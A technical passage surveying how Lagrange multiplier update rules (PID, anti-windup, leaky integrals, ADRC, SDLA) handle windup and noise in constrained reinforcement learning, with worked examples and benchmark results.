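A cost that cannot be negative can fall below the limit by at most the limit itself. With a limit of 25 and the same violation of 25, the parked drone would have a margin of 25, and λ would unwind in 200 updates instead of 2,500.

The effect is extreme when the constraint requires a probability close to 1. Peng, Duan and colleagues trained a simulated car to follow another car closely while keeping at least two meters away (*Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, 2021). The constraint set a minimum probability of keeping that distance for 40 time steps, or four seconds. The error is the required probability minus the achieved one. If the requirement is 0.999, even a perfectly safe policy has an error of only −0.001, so the integral falls by at most 0.001 per update.

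Suppose a policy's safe probability starts at 0.5 and stays there for 100 updates. The integral reaches 49.9, and unwinding it takes 49,900 perfectly safe updates. With a requirement of 0.9, the integral would reach 40 and unwind in 400 updates. In the car-following task, the full method needed only about 250 updates to reach the required probability, so an unwinding period of 49,900 updates would outlast any reasonable training run.

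The proportional term hardly reduces λ in this example. With the paper's gains, K_P = 15 and K_I = 0.6, the integral term adds 30 to λ, while the proportional term subtracts only 0.015 even when the policy is perfectly safe.

### The projection at zero

The simplest protection is the floor at zero that plain dual ascent and the PID rule already have. It prevents negative windup. Without it, 300 updates with a cost 10 below the limit would bring the sum of violations to −3,000. A later violation of 5 per update would then have to last 600 updates before the sum became positive and the penalty returned.

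The floor at zero does not correct a λ that has grown too large. It also turns noise into a small permanent penalty, because noise can push λ above zero but not below it. If the true cost is 0.5 below the limit, the standard error is 3.7 and α is 0.02, λ averages about 0.2 although its correct value is zero. Dual restarts remove positive windup too, but they also remove any penalty needed to enforce the constraint.

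### An upper cap on the multiplier

Adding a ceiling gives

new λ = min(λ_max, max(0, λ + α × error))

In the drone example, a cap of 10 would cut the recovery from 2,500 updates to 250. But the cap is hard to choose, because if λ_max is below λ⋆, the penalty can never become strong enough to end the violation. In the worked run, where λ⋆ is 1, a cap of 0.5 leaves half of the initial violation in place. In the two-lever problem, with λ_max = 0.9 and λ⋆ = 1, the costly lever always scores better, so the agent pulls it every time and incurs a cost of 1 against a limit of 0.3. If the multiplier stays at its cap while the cost remains above the limit, the cap may be too low or the limit may be unattainable.

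A safe cap follows from Slater's condition. If some policy stays below the limit by a margin m, then

λ⋆ ≤ (best return − return of that policy) / m

Suppose the best drone policy earns 50 more than a parked drone. Then λ⋆ is at most 2 when the limit is 25, and at most 25 when the limit is 2. Tight limits therefore slow the recovery and also call for a higher cap, which leaves more room for windup.

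*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, by Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), uses such a bound. Their program chooses one of several ready-made controllers for a quadrotor or a building before each episode. With losses between 0 and 1, λ⋆ is at most 1/m, and they set the cap, λ_max, to 2/m. Their bound on the cumulative violation has λ_max − λ⋆ in the denominator, so it grows without limit as the cap falls towards λ⋆ and does not apply to a lower cap.

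Their weight on the cost is also recalculated from scratch in each round. The program picks the smallest weight that brings the estimated cost down to the limit, or zero if the estimate is already below it, so there is no accumulated error to wind up. The violation was 6 to 9 times lower than with methods that accumulate errors. However, this approach needs a cost estimate for every available choice, which is practical for a short list of controllers but much harder for a robot's continuous movements.

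*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives the cap differently, making it large enough that any reduction in cost outweighs any gain in reward. With a maximum reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.99, a horizon of 1,000 steps and a smallest cost difference of 1, the formula gives more than two million even if every relevant state is certain to occur, so the cap offers no practical protection against windup.

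In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) adjust λ between test episodes while keeping the policy network fixed. They choose the cap beforehand from the return on training tasks, which protects the reward but doesn't ensure that the cap exceeds λ⋆ on a new task. Compared with having no multiplier, the adjustable multiplier lowered the average cost in all five environments and the final return in four, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cap.

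*Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy* (2021) gives every state its own multiplier. In a state with no safe action, the correct multiplier is infinite, so the method must clip it at λ_max. The cap then acts as a fixed penalty, and its size determines how the agent trades reward against a violation it cannot avoid.

### Capping the output but not the integral

In plain dual ascent, capping λ also caps the integral, but if a PID program caps only the final λ, the stored integral can keep growing.

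In the drone example, capping only the output at 10 would keep λ at 10 during the violation while the stored integral rose to 100. After the violation, λ would stay at 10 for another 2,250 updates, until the integral fell to 10. This error is easy to miss because the logged multiplier looks well controlled throughout.

OmniSafe's PID code behaves this way in one of its configurations. What it caps depends on two normalization options, `sum_norm` and `diff_norm`:

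| Options | Stored integral | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| `diff_norm` on | Between 0 and 1 | Between 0 and 1 |
| Only `sum_norm` on | At least 0, no cap | At least 0, no cap |
| Both off | At least 0, no cap | Between 0 and `penalty_max` |

The setting `penalty_max` therefore has no effect unless both options are off, and even then it limits only the output. To prevent windup, a user has to add one line that also caps the stored integral.

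### Freezing the integral at the cap

A better rule stops the accumulation while the output is at a bound. Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, combine such a rule with PPO and a penalty on disagreement between five cost critics. After each batch, the program computes a trial integral and a trial multiplier:

trial I = I + error

trial λ = λ + K_P × error + K_I × trial I + K_D × (error − previous error)

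The program then clips the multiplier λ to the range from 0 to 50. If the trial λ was outside this range and the error would push it further out, the program keeps the old integral; otherwise it accepts the new one. When the error changes sign at a bound, the program also clips the stored integral so that λ can leave the bound sooner.

Anti-windup lets recovery start with the first batch on the other side of the limit. The paper proves only that the integral cannot grow while λ is stuck at a bound, and it makes no claim about convergence. Anti-windup also does not reduce the harm from a cap below λ⋆.

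Hou and colleagues tested the rule by removing it and keeping everything else the same. Each entry in the table is the average of five runs of 500,000 steps, and all costs are per step. The worst-episode cost is the highest among 20 test episodes of the final policy.

| Task | Cost limit | Mean cost: with, without | Worst-episode cost: with, without | Return: with, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
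| Button1 | 0.65 | 0.285, 0.452 | 0.414, 0.668 | 16.3, 14.4 |
| Push1 | 0.65 | 0.290, 0.329 | 0.515, 0.554 | 0.15, 0.40 |
| Hopper | 0.016 | 0.007, 0.008 | 0.007, 0.008 | 851, 340 |

Costs were higher without the rule on all three tasks, most clearly on Button1, but the spread between runs is large. On Button1, the worst-episode cost with the rule had a standard deviation of 0.325. The test covers only final policies, so it does not measure violations during training.

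Removing anti-windup raised the cost here, although it might be expected to make the policy too cautious. The likely reason is windup while λ is at its floor of zero. In the paper's longer main runs, λ was positive in only 14% of updates on average, and in under 8% on Button1. This controller's stored integral has no floor of its own, so without the freezing rule it keeps getting more negative while the policy is safe.

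With the paper's gains, K_P = 0.2 and K_I = 0.02, 100 updates at 0.5 below the limit would lower the integral from 0 to −50. If the policy then exceeded the limit by 0.5, λ would stay at zero for about 90 updates. The delay is this long because the rule adds its terms to the previous λ, which accumulates the integral twice, as the formula in OmniSafe's documentation also does. Removing anti-windup from an ordinary PID controller with a floor on the integral might therefore do less damage.

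### Feeding the capped output back

Back-calculation corrects the stored integral instead of freezing it. The program compares the capped output with the value it had before capping and feeds a fraction ρ of the difference back:

new I = I + α × error + ρ × (capped λ − uncapped λ)

Between the bounds, the difference is zero and the rule is ordinary integral control. Above the cap, the difference is negative and pulls the integral down. Lawrence and colleagues explain that recovery is slow when ρ is close to zero and speeds up as ρ increases. They used a reinforcement learning algorithm to tune ρ together with the PID gains, but for controllers of physical processes, not for multipliers.

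The SPPID method of Centorrino and colleagues applies the same idea to the floor at zero. Written for discrete updates, with ξ as the stored value, the rule is

λ = max(0, ξ + K_P × error)

new ξ = ξ + k(λ − ξ)

While λ is positive, the second line adds kK_P times the error to ξ, so kK_P serves as α. When λ is zero, ξ shrinks by the fraction k at every update, so it decays toward zero during a long safe stretch and doesn't drift below it. With this rule, the method converges to the solution in continuous time for convex problems.

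One drawback is that the integral gain is tied to k, so a slow integral also decays slowly. With K_P = 2 and k = 0.01 (α = 0.02), a leftover ξ takes 69 updates to halve. The other drawback is that the feedback acts only when λ is at the floor. In the drone example, a ξ of 100 with a cost 2 below the limit gives λ = 96, which is above the floor, so ξ falls by only the usual 0.04 per update. Adding an upper cap to the first line would solve this second problem, because ξ always moves towards the applied λ and so could never rise past the cap.

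### Switching the integral off at large errors

Peng and colleagues prevent the sum from growing in the first place. Their rule, called integral separation, ignores large errors and gives medium ones less weight:

new I = max(0, I + K_S × error)

In the car-following task, K_S is 0 for errors above 0.2, 0.3 for errors between 0.05 and 0.2, and 1 for smaller errors, including negative ones. With a required probability of 0.999, the integral stays off until the policy is safe in 79.9% of cases and accumulates at its full rate from 94.9%. While the integral is off, the proportional term has to correct the violation.

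This makes the rule unsuitable for plain dual ascent, which has no proportional term. A large initial violation would keep the integral at zero, so λ would stay at zero and the policy would never improve. A proportional gain that is too small can also keep the integral from starting. In the worked run, the proportional term alone reduces the violation from 1 to 1/(1 + K_P). If the integral switches on at 0.2, K_P must be above 4. With K_P = 3, the violation settles at 0.25 and the integral stays off.

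Separation also leaves some windup. An error of 0.04 is small enough to count in full, so 20 updates with that error add 0.8 to the integral. Removing it takes 800 perfectly safe updates.

The paper tests separation alone, on the 0.999 requirement, starting from five hand-picked unsafe policies. Without separation, the integral shot up, the policy quickly became completely safe, and the reward then stayed low because the integral fell slowly. Separation prevented this. The paper reports the results only as curves. Because the starting policies were chosen to provoke windup, the results show that separation works when windup is severe, but not how often severe windup occurs.

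A second test varied the medium weight from 0.1 to 0.5 with a required safe probability of 90%. The safe probability stayed between 89.9% and 90.8%, so the exact weight seems to matter little in that range. Peng and colleagues also ran the full method on a real wheeled robot, which avoided a moving obstacle in five scenarios, but they did not repeat the ablation on the robot.

### A leaky integral

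Another approach is to let old errors fade. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, replace the sum with a weighted average:

new I = I + w(error − I)

where w is between 0 and 1. If the average starts at zero, it can never exceed the largest error so far, however long the violation lasts. A violation of 25 gives an I of at most 25, after 200 updates or 20,000.

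But an average of errors is zero when all recent errors are zero, so the rule can't hold λ at a positive value once the cost is exactly at the limit. Some violation has to remain to supply the penalty, and it settles at

violation = λ⋆/(K_P + K_I)

With λ⋆ = 2 and gains that add up to 0.5, the drone would exceed its limit by 4 late steps. The leaky rule is a second proportional term with a smoothed input. A user can compensate by lowering the cost limit in the program, but the right reduction depends on λ⋆, which is unknown in advance.

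The published pseudocode differs from this formula by adding only the positive part of w(error − I), so I can rise but never fall. One long violation early in training would then leave a permanent penalty, which is worse than the windup that the method is meant to fix. Reimplementations should use the formula in the text and then floor the result at zero.

Zhang and colleagues compared the leaky rule with an ordinary PID controller and with proportional control alone on CarGoal1, a Safety Gym navigation task, with a cost limit of 25. PID often violated the limit and its return was erratic. Proportional control had a low return, which they attribute to a lasting error. The leaky version met the limit with a good return. The comparison covers only one task, and they report the results only as curves. Their counts of violations during training come from a different ablation, which varied the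 exploration rule and the critic's loss, so these counts do not measure the leak's effect.

### The rules on the same violation

The next table applies each rule to the drone example, which has 27 late steps for 200 updates and then none, against a limit of 2. Rules with a cap use a cap of 10. All rows assume the same sequence of costs. This is a fair approximation for the rule that divides by 1 + λ, because the cost already has 91% of the weight at λ = 10.

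| Rule | Highest λ | Updates until λ falls below 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Floor at zero only | 100 | 2,425 |
| Cap on the output only | 10 | 2,425 |
| Integral frozen at the cap | 10 | 175 |
| Capped output fed back, ρ = 0.1 | 10 | 200 |
| Leaky integral, w = 0.01, K_I = 2 | 43 | 190 |
| Integral off for errors above 10, K_P = 0.2 | 5 | 0 |

Freezing is the easiest of these to add to existing code because it needs only one condition, and it introduces no bias as long as the cap is above λ⋆. Separation recovers fastest but depends on a well-chosen proportional gain. For λ⋆ = 2, the leaky integral would leave a permanent violation of 1, which is half this limit.

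### Smoothing the cost signal

Noise is a separate problem from windup, but its usual remedy, the moving average from the νPI rule, can make windup worse. The average keeps a share ν of its old value at each update, so a measurement that is k updates old has a weight of (1 − ν)νᵏ. The average age of the data is therefore ν/(1 − ν) updates, and the average lags behind a steadily rising cost by the same number of updates. If the noise is independent between batches, averaging multiplies its standard deviation by √((1 − ν)/(1 + ν)).

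The table uses the earlier standard error of 3.7 late steps. The last column gives the batch size that would reduce the noise by the same amount without any delay.

| ν | Lag in updates | Remaining noise | Equivalent batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.7 | 1 × |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.1 | 3 × |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.85 | 19 × |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.59 | 39 × |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.26 | 199 × |

Suppose the cost rises by 2 per batch. With ν = 0.9, the average stays 18 below the true cost, so it crosses the limit nine updates late, when the true cost is 18 above the limit. Smoothing also reduces the noise by about three quarters. Whether this reduction is worth the delay depends on which term of the controller receives the smoothed signal.

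### Which inputs to smooth

Smoothing helps the integral term least, because that term already sums many batches, and the delay that smoothing adds is harmful. Smoothing the input of plain dual ascent is equivalent to using positive momentum with β = ν and a step size of (1 − ν)α, so it removes damping in the same way.

Smoothing also prolongs windup. When the drone's late steps drop from 27 to zero, an average with ν = 0.9 stays above the limit of 2 for another 24 updates and adds 3.5 to λ. With ν = 0.99, it stays above the limit for 258 updates and adds 39. OmniSafe's PID code avoids this by integrating the raw error.

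The proportional term benefits more from smoothing, as in νPI's fairness experiment, but smoothing also removes some of the friction the term is meant to provide. With ν = 0.9, about 99% of the friction remains if the oscillation has a period of 630 updates, 75% at a period of 100, and only 15% at a period of 20.

The derivative term needs smoothing most, but the starting value of the average matters. In OmniSafe's code, both the average and the older value it is compared with start at zero, so an agent with a constant cost of 50 appears to have a rising cost. If the average keeps 90% of its old value and the comparison reaches back 15 updates, the apparent rise peaks at about 40 on the fifteenth update and then fades. With K_D = 0.05, that peak wrongly adds 2 to λ. Starting both values at the first measured cost removes the error.

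None of the ablations by Peng, Hou or Zhang and their colleagues varies the smoothing. The figures above come from the linear model and the assumption of independent noise, so they are a starting point for tuning, not measured effects on a deep agent.

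## Estimating disturbances and tightening the cost limit gradually

A PID controller uses the final cost limit as its target from the first update and keeps the gains the user chose. An untrained agent's cost may be far above the limit, so the largest errors come first, and gains that suit early training may not suit later training. Zhang and colleagues' ADRC Lagrangian method instead lowers the effective limit gradually and adjusts the gains while estimating everything other than λ that changes the cost. ADRC stands for active disturbance rejection control, which Han introduced to control engineering in 1998.

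### The reference path

The method replaces the limit d in the error with a moving target r, which starts at the agent's initial cost and follows the equation

d²r/dt² = −2c_r dr/dt − c_r²(r − d)

This is a critically damped oscillator, so r approaches d without cycling. The constant c_r sets how fast. If x₀ is the initial cost and v₀ its initial rate of change, the solution is

r(t) = d + (x₀ − d)e^(−c_r t) + (v₀ + c_r(x₀ − d)) t e^(−c_r t)

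Suppose the agent starts at a steady cost of 100, the limit is 25 and c_r is 0.1 per update. Then r(t) = 25 + 75(1 + 0.1t)e^(−0.1t):

| Update | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target r | 100 | 80.2 | 55.5 | 39.9 | 31.9 | 26.3 | 25.0 |

This makes the first multiplier much smaller. With the gains of the paper's PID baseline (K_P = 0.1, K_I = K_D = 0.01), an error of 75 gives λ = 8.25 before any smoothing. On the path, the initial error is zero and λ starts at 0.75.

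The real limit stays at 25 while the target is relaxed, so an agent that followed this path exactly would exceed the limit throughout, with a cumulative violation of about 2 × 75/0.1 = 1,500. Halving c_r would double that total. The path can therefore reduce violations only by preventing later overshoot, and it offers no protection where early violations do physical harm. Zhang and colleagues count violations against the true limit, so their results include this early excess.

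### The observer and the update

The method models the cost x by

d²x/dt² = f − λ

where the disturbance f stands for everything except the penalty: the pull of the reward, sampling noise and changes in the policy. (The paper's main text has a plus sign before λ, but its appendix uses the minus sign, which is correct because a larger penalty lowers the cost.) In principle f is the cost's acceleration plus λ, but noise would swamp an acceleration computed from three batches. The program instead runs an observer, which keeps a smoothed estimate f̂ that moves towards f:

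df̂/dt = ω(f − f̂)

A larger observer gain ω makes the estimate faster and noisier. Now let e be the measured cost minus r. The multiplier is

λ = k_ap e + k_ad de/dt + f̂ − d²r/dt²

with two gains that the user chooses. If f̂ were exact, it would cancel the disturbance, and e would behave like a damped spring. Substituting the observer's equation gives

λ = (k_ap + ωk_ad)e + ωk_ap∫e dt + (k_ad + ω)de/dt − d²r/dt²

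The first three terms are an ordinary PID rule, so fixing r at d and holding ω constant gives PID control. The method adds the moving target r and a gain ω that changes during training. The code keeps the PID rule's three lower bounds of zero. A reimplementation should use the derivative gain from the derivation, ω + k_ad, because the published pseudocode has ω + k_ap instead.

PID is a special case of the method only if K_P × K_D is greater than K_I, because the method requires a positive k_ad and a PID rule can't otherwise be rewritten with one. The baseline gains fail this test, since 0.001 is less than 0.01, and so does plain dual ascent. In the paper's model, the same inequality determines whether the loop is stable. The model therefore predicts that both baselines diverge, which is a reason to doubt the model. In this model, λ changes the acceleration of the cost, whereas in the linear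 loop of the earlier sections it changes the speed. Zhang and colleagues call the equation a local abstraction.

The frequency analysis proves only that f̂ tracks the disturbance better than the integral term of the same controller does. It doesn't compare f̂ with a separately tuned PID rule.

The program sets ω above a lower bound computed from the measured costs. One part of the bound is (L₁ − k_ap)/k_ad, where L₁ is the largest observed ratio between a change in the cost's acceleration and a change in the cost. Pure noise typically gives a ratio of about 3 if time is counted in updates, and the maximum over a run is higher. With the default k_ap = 0.1 and k_ad = 0.01, an L₁ of 3 requires an ω of at least 290, which makes the integral gain at least 29, almost three thousand times the PID baseline's. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a much more aggressive controller rather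 than a better estimate of the disturbance.

### Violations during training

Zhang and colleagues compared the three rules on twelve tasks from OmniSafe. Each of three simulated robots (Car, Racecar and the four-legged Ant) had four tasks, which were reaching goals, pressing buttons, pushing a box and moving in a circle. The researchers trained policies on every task with four learning algorithms, using five random seeds and a cost limit of 25. PPO and TRPO (a similar method that explicitly limits policy change) learn only from fresh batches of experience, while DDPG and TD3 also reuse stored experience.

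The table gives the results on RacecarGoal. Each cell lists plain dual ascent, PID and ADRC in that order.

| Algorithm | Violation rate (%) | Violation size | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 80.9, 72.3, 47.1 | 31.2, 27.1, 12.3 | 54.2, 49.0, 30.1 |
| TRPO | 64.3, 49.3, 34.0 | 22.9, 11.7, 6.2 | 43.7, 30.9, 22.0 |
| DDPG | 71.4, 72.1, 68.4 | 18.5, 17.9, 17.8 | 40.8, 40.3, 39.4 |
| TD3 | 75.3, 73.3, 71.2 | 19.9, 19.2, 17.6 | 42.6, 41.6, 39.7 |

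The violation rate is the share of training episodes whose cost exceeds the limit. The paper defines the violation size as the average excess in those episodes only, but this is inconsistent with its reported mean costs. For PPO with plain dual ascent, if 80.9% of episodes exceeded the limit by an average of 31.2, the mean cost could be at most about 50, whereas the paper reports 54.2. The figures fit an average over all episodes, with safe ones counted as zero, so the column gives the cumulative violation per episode.

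ADRC more than halved that violation for PPO, but PPO's mean cost was still above the limit. Runs also varied a lot. The violation rate had a standard deviation of 25 points with PID and 22 with ADRC, so the 25-point gap between their mean rates is only about 1.7 standard errors. ADRC hardly helped DDPG and TD3, and on RacecarButton both algorithms violated the limit more often with ADRC than with plain dual ascent (85% against 76% for DDPG).

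The PID baseline may have been weakly damped. By the earlier rule of thumb, its gains of K_P = 0.1 and K_I = 0.01 are enough for critical damping only if the cost oscillates with a period of about 30 updates or less. On RacecarPush with PPO, PID had a higher violation rate (70.8%) than plain dual ascent (57.9%) or ADRC (47.3%).

In a separate test on CarCircle, the researchers ran a final TRPO policy trained with each rule for one 5,000-step episode. They counted 496 unsafe steps for plain dual ascent, 320 for PID and 132 for ADRC. A limit of 25 per 1,000 steps would allow 125 over 5,000 steps.

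The abstract reports reductions of up to 74% in violation rate, 89% in violation size and 67% in mean cost. All three figures match a best case in a sensitivity test, PPO on RacecarGoal with k_ap = 0.01, where the violation rate was 20.4% for ADRC and 79.3% for PID. It is unclear which experiment produced these ADRC results, because an appendix table lists the same ones for TRPO on CarPush. PID's violation rate there was 38.4%, so the reduction would be 47%. In the five-seed comparison for PPO on RacecarGoal, ADRC's violation rate was 35% lower than PID's and 42% lower than that of plain dual ascent.

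### The contribution of each part

An ablation removed the moving target and the adaptive gain in turn. The table gives violation rates in percent.

| Version | RacecarGoal, TRPO | RacecarGoal, PPO | CarButton, TRPO | CarButton, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 44.6 | 79.3 | 85.2 | 99.9 |
| Moving target, PID's gains | 40.5 | 65.4 | 71.9 | 99.9 |
| Fixed target, adaptive ω | 31.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 92.5 |
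| Full ADRC | 29.1 | 33.1 | 26.4 | 93.7 |

On RacecarGoal, the adaptive gain contributed more than the path. However, two other tables in the paper have the labels of the two partial versions swapped for PPO on this task, so the PPO results here could be reversed. On CarButton with TRPO, neither part alone reduced the rate much, but together they cut it by more than two thirds. With PPO on the same task, no version came close to meeting the limit.

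### Returns beside violations

An agent can easily lower its violation rate by doing less, so the returns matter too. Zhang and colleagues tabulate them for two more tasks, in which a hopping robot and a swimming robot must limit their speed. Each cell lists the PID result first and the ADRC result second, averaged over training.

| Task and algorithm | Violation rate (%) | Mean cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
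| Hopper, PPO | 40.3, 17.4 | 23.9, 17.4 | 1,366, 1,156 |
| Hopper, TRPO | 39.3, 0.9 | 24.4, 12.0 | 1,448, 1,081 |
| Swimmer, PPO | 28.3, 7.0 | 23.6, 18.3 | 32.5, 29.1 |
| Swimmer, TRPO | 35.4, 11.3 | 22.5, 20.8 | 27.7, 35.7 |

Return was lower with ADRC in three of the four cases. ADRC was over-conservative with TRPO on Hopper, where the mean cost was less than half the limit and the return was a quarter lower. TRPO's final Hopper policy looks better with ADRC, because its return was 1,384, compared with 1,038 with PID. But on a running task, adding ADRC to RCPO, an older Lagrangian method, reduced the final return from 2,297 to 1,642, even though RCPO's final policy met the limit without ADRC.

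Noise also lowered the return. On Swimmer with TRPO, injecting noise with a standard deviation of 5 cut ADRC's average training return from 35.7 to 16.2, while the violation rate fell to 5.9%.

### Other ways to tighten a limit

After the first update, a reference path depends only on time, so it keeps tightening even if the agent has stopped improving. Other methods adapt the limit to the agent's progress. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) considers tasks that give a reward only at a goal. Under a tight final budget, an untrained agent may never reach the goal, which leaves it no reward to learn from. Among the budgets that still give the current policy a useful learning signal, the method picks the one closest to the final budget.

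*Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) trains walking robots with a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that goes to infinity as the cost approaches its limit. The barrier works only while the cost is below the limit, so when a policy's cost is too high, the method temporarily raises the limit to fit it. The steep barrier then pushes the cost down towards the real limit. *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) also adapts the cost limit during training, and its experiments include a simulated four-legged robot with a final limit of 2.

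The controller can also adjust the cost limit instead of the multiplier. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), a schedule supplies a reference limit for each epoch. After training for one epoch, the program smooths the difference between the reference and the measured cost and passes it through a proportional-integral rule with anti-windup. It then changes the limit by the result, up to a fixed maximum per epoch, so one bad measurement cannot move the limit far.

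### Structural dual adaptation

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (SDLA) drops the accumulated error altogether. With the policy fixed, the λ that minimizes the Lagrangian jumps from zero to its cap as the cost crosses the limit, and SDLA replaces this jump with a gradual response. For a batch of episodes with returns R_i and costs C_i, it minimizes

g(λ) = τ log(average of exp((R_i − λC_i)/τ)) + λ(d − average cost) + λ²/(2β)

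over λ between 0 and a cap. One iteration has three steps:

1. The agent collects a batch, and PPO updates the policy with the λ from the previous iteration.
2. The program computes each episode's discounted return and cost. The limit d must be on the same discounted scale.
3. Ternary search finds the λ that minimizes g, for use in the next iteration. Fifteen steps narrow an interval of 10 to about 0.02.

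Setting the slope of g to zero gives the formula from the section on optimisers, λ = β(average cost + weighted cost − d). In the weighted cost, episodes with a higher score, R_i − λC_i, get more weight. At the default τ = 1, an episode that scores 5 higher than another gets about 150 times as much weight, so the weighted cost is often close to the cost of the single highest-scoring episode.

The weighted cost also keeps λ from growing too large. For example, suppose the cost limit is 25 and there are two episodes, one with return 10 and cost 40, and the other with return 8 and cost 10. With no penalty, the first episode gets most of the weight, and the weighted cost is 36. Once λ passes 0.07, the safer episode scores higher, and the weighted cost soon falls to 10. At the default β = 0.1, the solution is λ = 0.1 × (25 + 10 − 25) = 1.

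If every episode has the same cost C, the rule becomes λ = β(2C − d). The penalty starts at half the limit, and with β = 0.1 it is 1.5 at a cost of 20, 2.5 at 25 and 5.5 at 40. With no integral term to correct a lasting error, training settles where the formula produces the multiplier that the policy needs:

C = (d + λ⋆/β)/2

Strictly, λ⋆ here is the correct multiplier for the cost at which training settles. If λ⋆ is 1, the cost settles at 17.5, leaving part of the allowance unused. If λ⋆ is 5, the cost settles at 37.5, permanently violating the limit. The cost settles exactly on the limit only if λ⋆ = βd = 2.5. The paper's bounds show the same trade-off, since raising β tightens the bound on the violation but loosens the bound on lost reward. Its convergence proof requires a small enough β and covers policies stored as tables, not neural networks.

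### SDLA's results

The main experiments used PPO with five seeds and a cost limit of 25 on speed-limited robot tasks. The violation rate here is the share of logged updates where the cost exceeded the limit, and the excess is averaged over all updates.

| Task | Rule | Violation rate | Average excess | Final return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Plain dual ascent | 38.7% | 3.25 | 3,206 |
| Ant | SDLA | 6.7% | 0.18 | 3,200 |
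| Walker | Plain dual ascent | 41.7% | 4.90 | 2,982 |
| Walker | SDLA | 13.0% | 1.41 | 3,147 |

The multiplier changed about ten times as much per update under SDLA, so a smooth λ curve is not a reliable sign of a safe run. However, the comparison has no PID baseline, and a proportional term would also let λ react faster.

In an ablation on Ant, the violation rate was 52.9% when the penalty started at the full limit. Starting the penalty early, at half the limit, lowered the rate to 24.8%, and also using the current average cost lowered it to 6.7%. A user could get the same early start with any of the other rules by setting a stricter limit.

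PID does appear as a baseline on HASARD, a benchmark of 18 settings in which agents act from first-person camera images. SDLA's mean cost met the budget in all 18 settings and PID's in nine, though PID never exceeded it by more than about 5%. In the easiest version of one task, SDLA earned a return of 19.5, compared with 9.0 for PID and only 9.7 for unconstrained PPO. A constraint cannot raise the best achievable return, so exploration or differences between the training runs, rather than the multiplier, must explain much of that gap. The baseline results came from archived runs, mostly three per setting.

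In *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) keep a memory, u, but limit how much one noisy batch can change it. The policy uses λ = max(0, u + ρ × error), and u then moves a fraction of the way towards λ. This update has the same form as the discrete version of SPPID, the anti-windup rule of Centorrino and colleagues. Liu and colleagues tested the method on optimization, allocation and ranking problems, not on reinforcement learning.

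### What the user has to tune

| Rule | Settings | Effect of a poor choice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain dual ascent | α, starting λ | Slow correction or large swings |
| PID | K_P, K_I, K_D, smoothing | Weak damping, or λ follows the noise |
| ADRC | k_ap, k_ad, c_r, smoothing | Much of the advantage over PID disappears |
| SDLA | β, τ, cap on λ | Cost settles above or far below the limit |

ADRC has as many settings as PID and computes only ω automatically, so the rest must still be set by hand, although the method is meant to end manual tuning. On RacecarGoal with PPO, raising k_ap from 0.1 to 1 increased the violation rate from 33% to 70%, and raising c_r from 0.1 to 0.25 increased it to 63%. PID's rate in the same tests was 79%, higher than ADRC's at every setting. With TRPO, ADRC was less sensitive, and its violation rate stayed between 29% and 41% for all five values of c_r.

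SDLA appears less sensitive to tuning in its own sweep. On Ant, the final cost stayed below 25 for every β from 0.1 upwards, including a version without the quadratic term, and the return varied by less than 4%. The sweep covered only one task and no values below 0.1, where the formula predicts violations.

Like the PID gains, SDLA's settings depend on the scale of the rewards. If the rewards are ten times larger, β, τ and the cap must also be ten times larger. The ratio of gradient lengths that Stooke and colleagues use would not be enough to remove this dependence, because the returns also enter the function that determines λ.

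## Comparing the update rules on common benchmarks

Most results for each rule come from the people who proposed it. When other groups compare PID and plain dual ascent, neither is reliably better, and the same rule can look over-conservative in one study and unsafe in another.

### Eight tasks at two cost limits

In the March 2026 revision of their study, Spoor and colleagues compared three rules: plain dual ascent, PID, and a multiplier fixed at the value that their sweep of fixed multipliers suggested for each cost limit. They trained PPO agents on four navigation tasks with cost limits of 10 and 25, and on four speed-limited tasks with cost limits of 25 and 400. They ran every combination of task and limit with ten seeds, for 35 million steps per run. The table shows seven of the sixteen combinations, with the return first and the cost second.

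| Task | Cost limit | Fixed multiplier | Plain dual ascent | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 25 | 45.2, 4.8 | 41.8, 19.9 | 46.1, 23.4 |
| Goal | 10 | 5.8, 8.5 | 6.6, 9.1 | 22.3, 27.5 |
| Goal | 25 | 23.8, 25.5 | 22.8, 25.5 | 24.7, 30.8 |
| Button | 25 | 3.8, 14.1 | 5.6, 26.7 | 5.4, 24.9 |
| Walker | 25 | 2,669, 3.0 | 3,128, 22.6 | 3,132, 29.8 |
| Ant | 25 | −2,602, 0.5 | 3,387, 27.8 | 3,332, 18.6 |
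| HalfCheetah | 400 | 4,089, 284 | 2,940, 315 | 3,366, 387 |

Among rules whose mean cost met the limit, plain dual ascent had the highest return in seven of the sixteen combinations, PID in six and the fixed multiplier in two. In the remaining one, Goal with a limit of 25, all three rules exceeded the limit. Plain dual ascent met the limit in twelve combinations, and PID and the fixed multiplier each met it in nine. On the same task, the best rule often changed with the limit, so Spoor and colleagues conclude that no rule is consistently best.

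Returns need to be compared together with costs. On Goal with a limit of 10, PID's return of 22.3 was more than three times that of plain dual ascent, but its cost was 27.5, almost three times the limit. With a limit of 25, plain dual ascent reached a similar return of 22.8 at a cost of 25.5, so PID's apparent advantage came from exceeding the limit.

Many of the safe or unsafe verdicts are also close. On Button with a limit of 25, PID has a mean cost of 24.9 with a standard deviation of 8.4 across runs, so about half of the runs probably exceeded the limit. Plain dual ascent counts as unsafe there with a mean cost of 26.7, but the two means differ by less than one standard error. In 19 of the 32 results for the two learned rules, the mean cost is within two standard errors of the limit, so another ten seeds could easily change whether a rule counts as safe.

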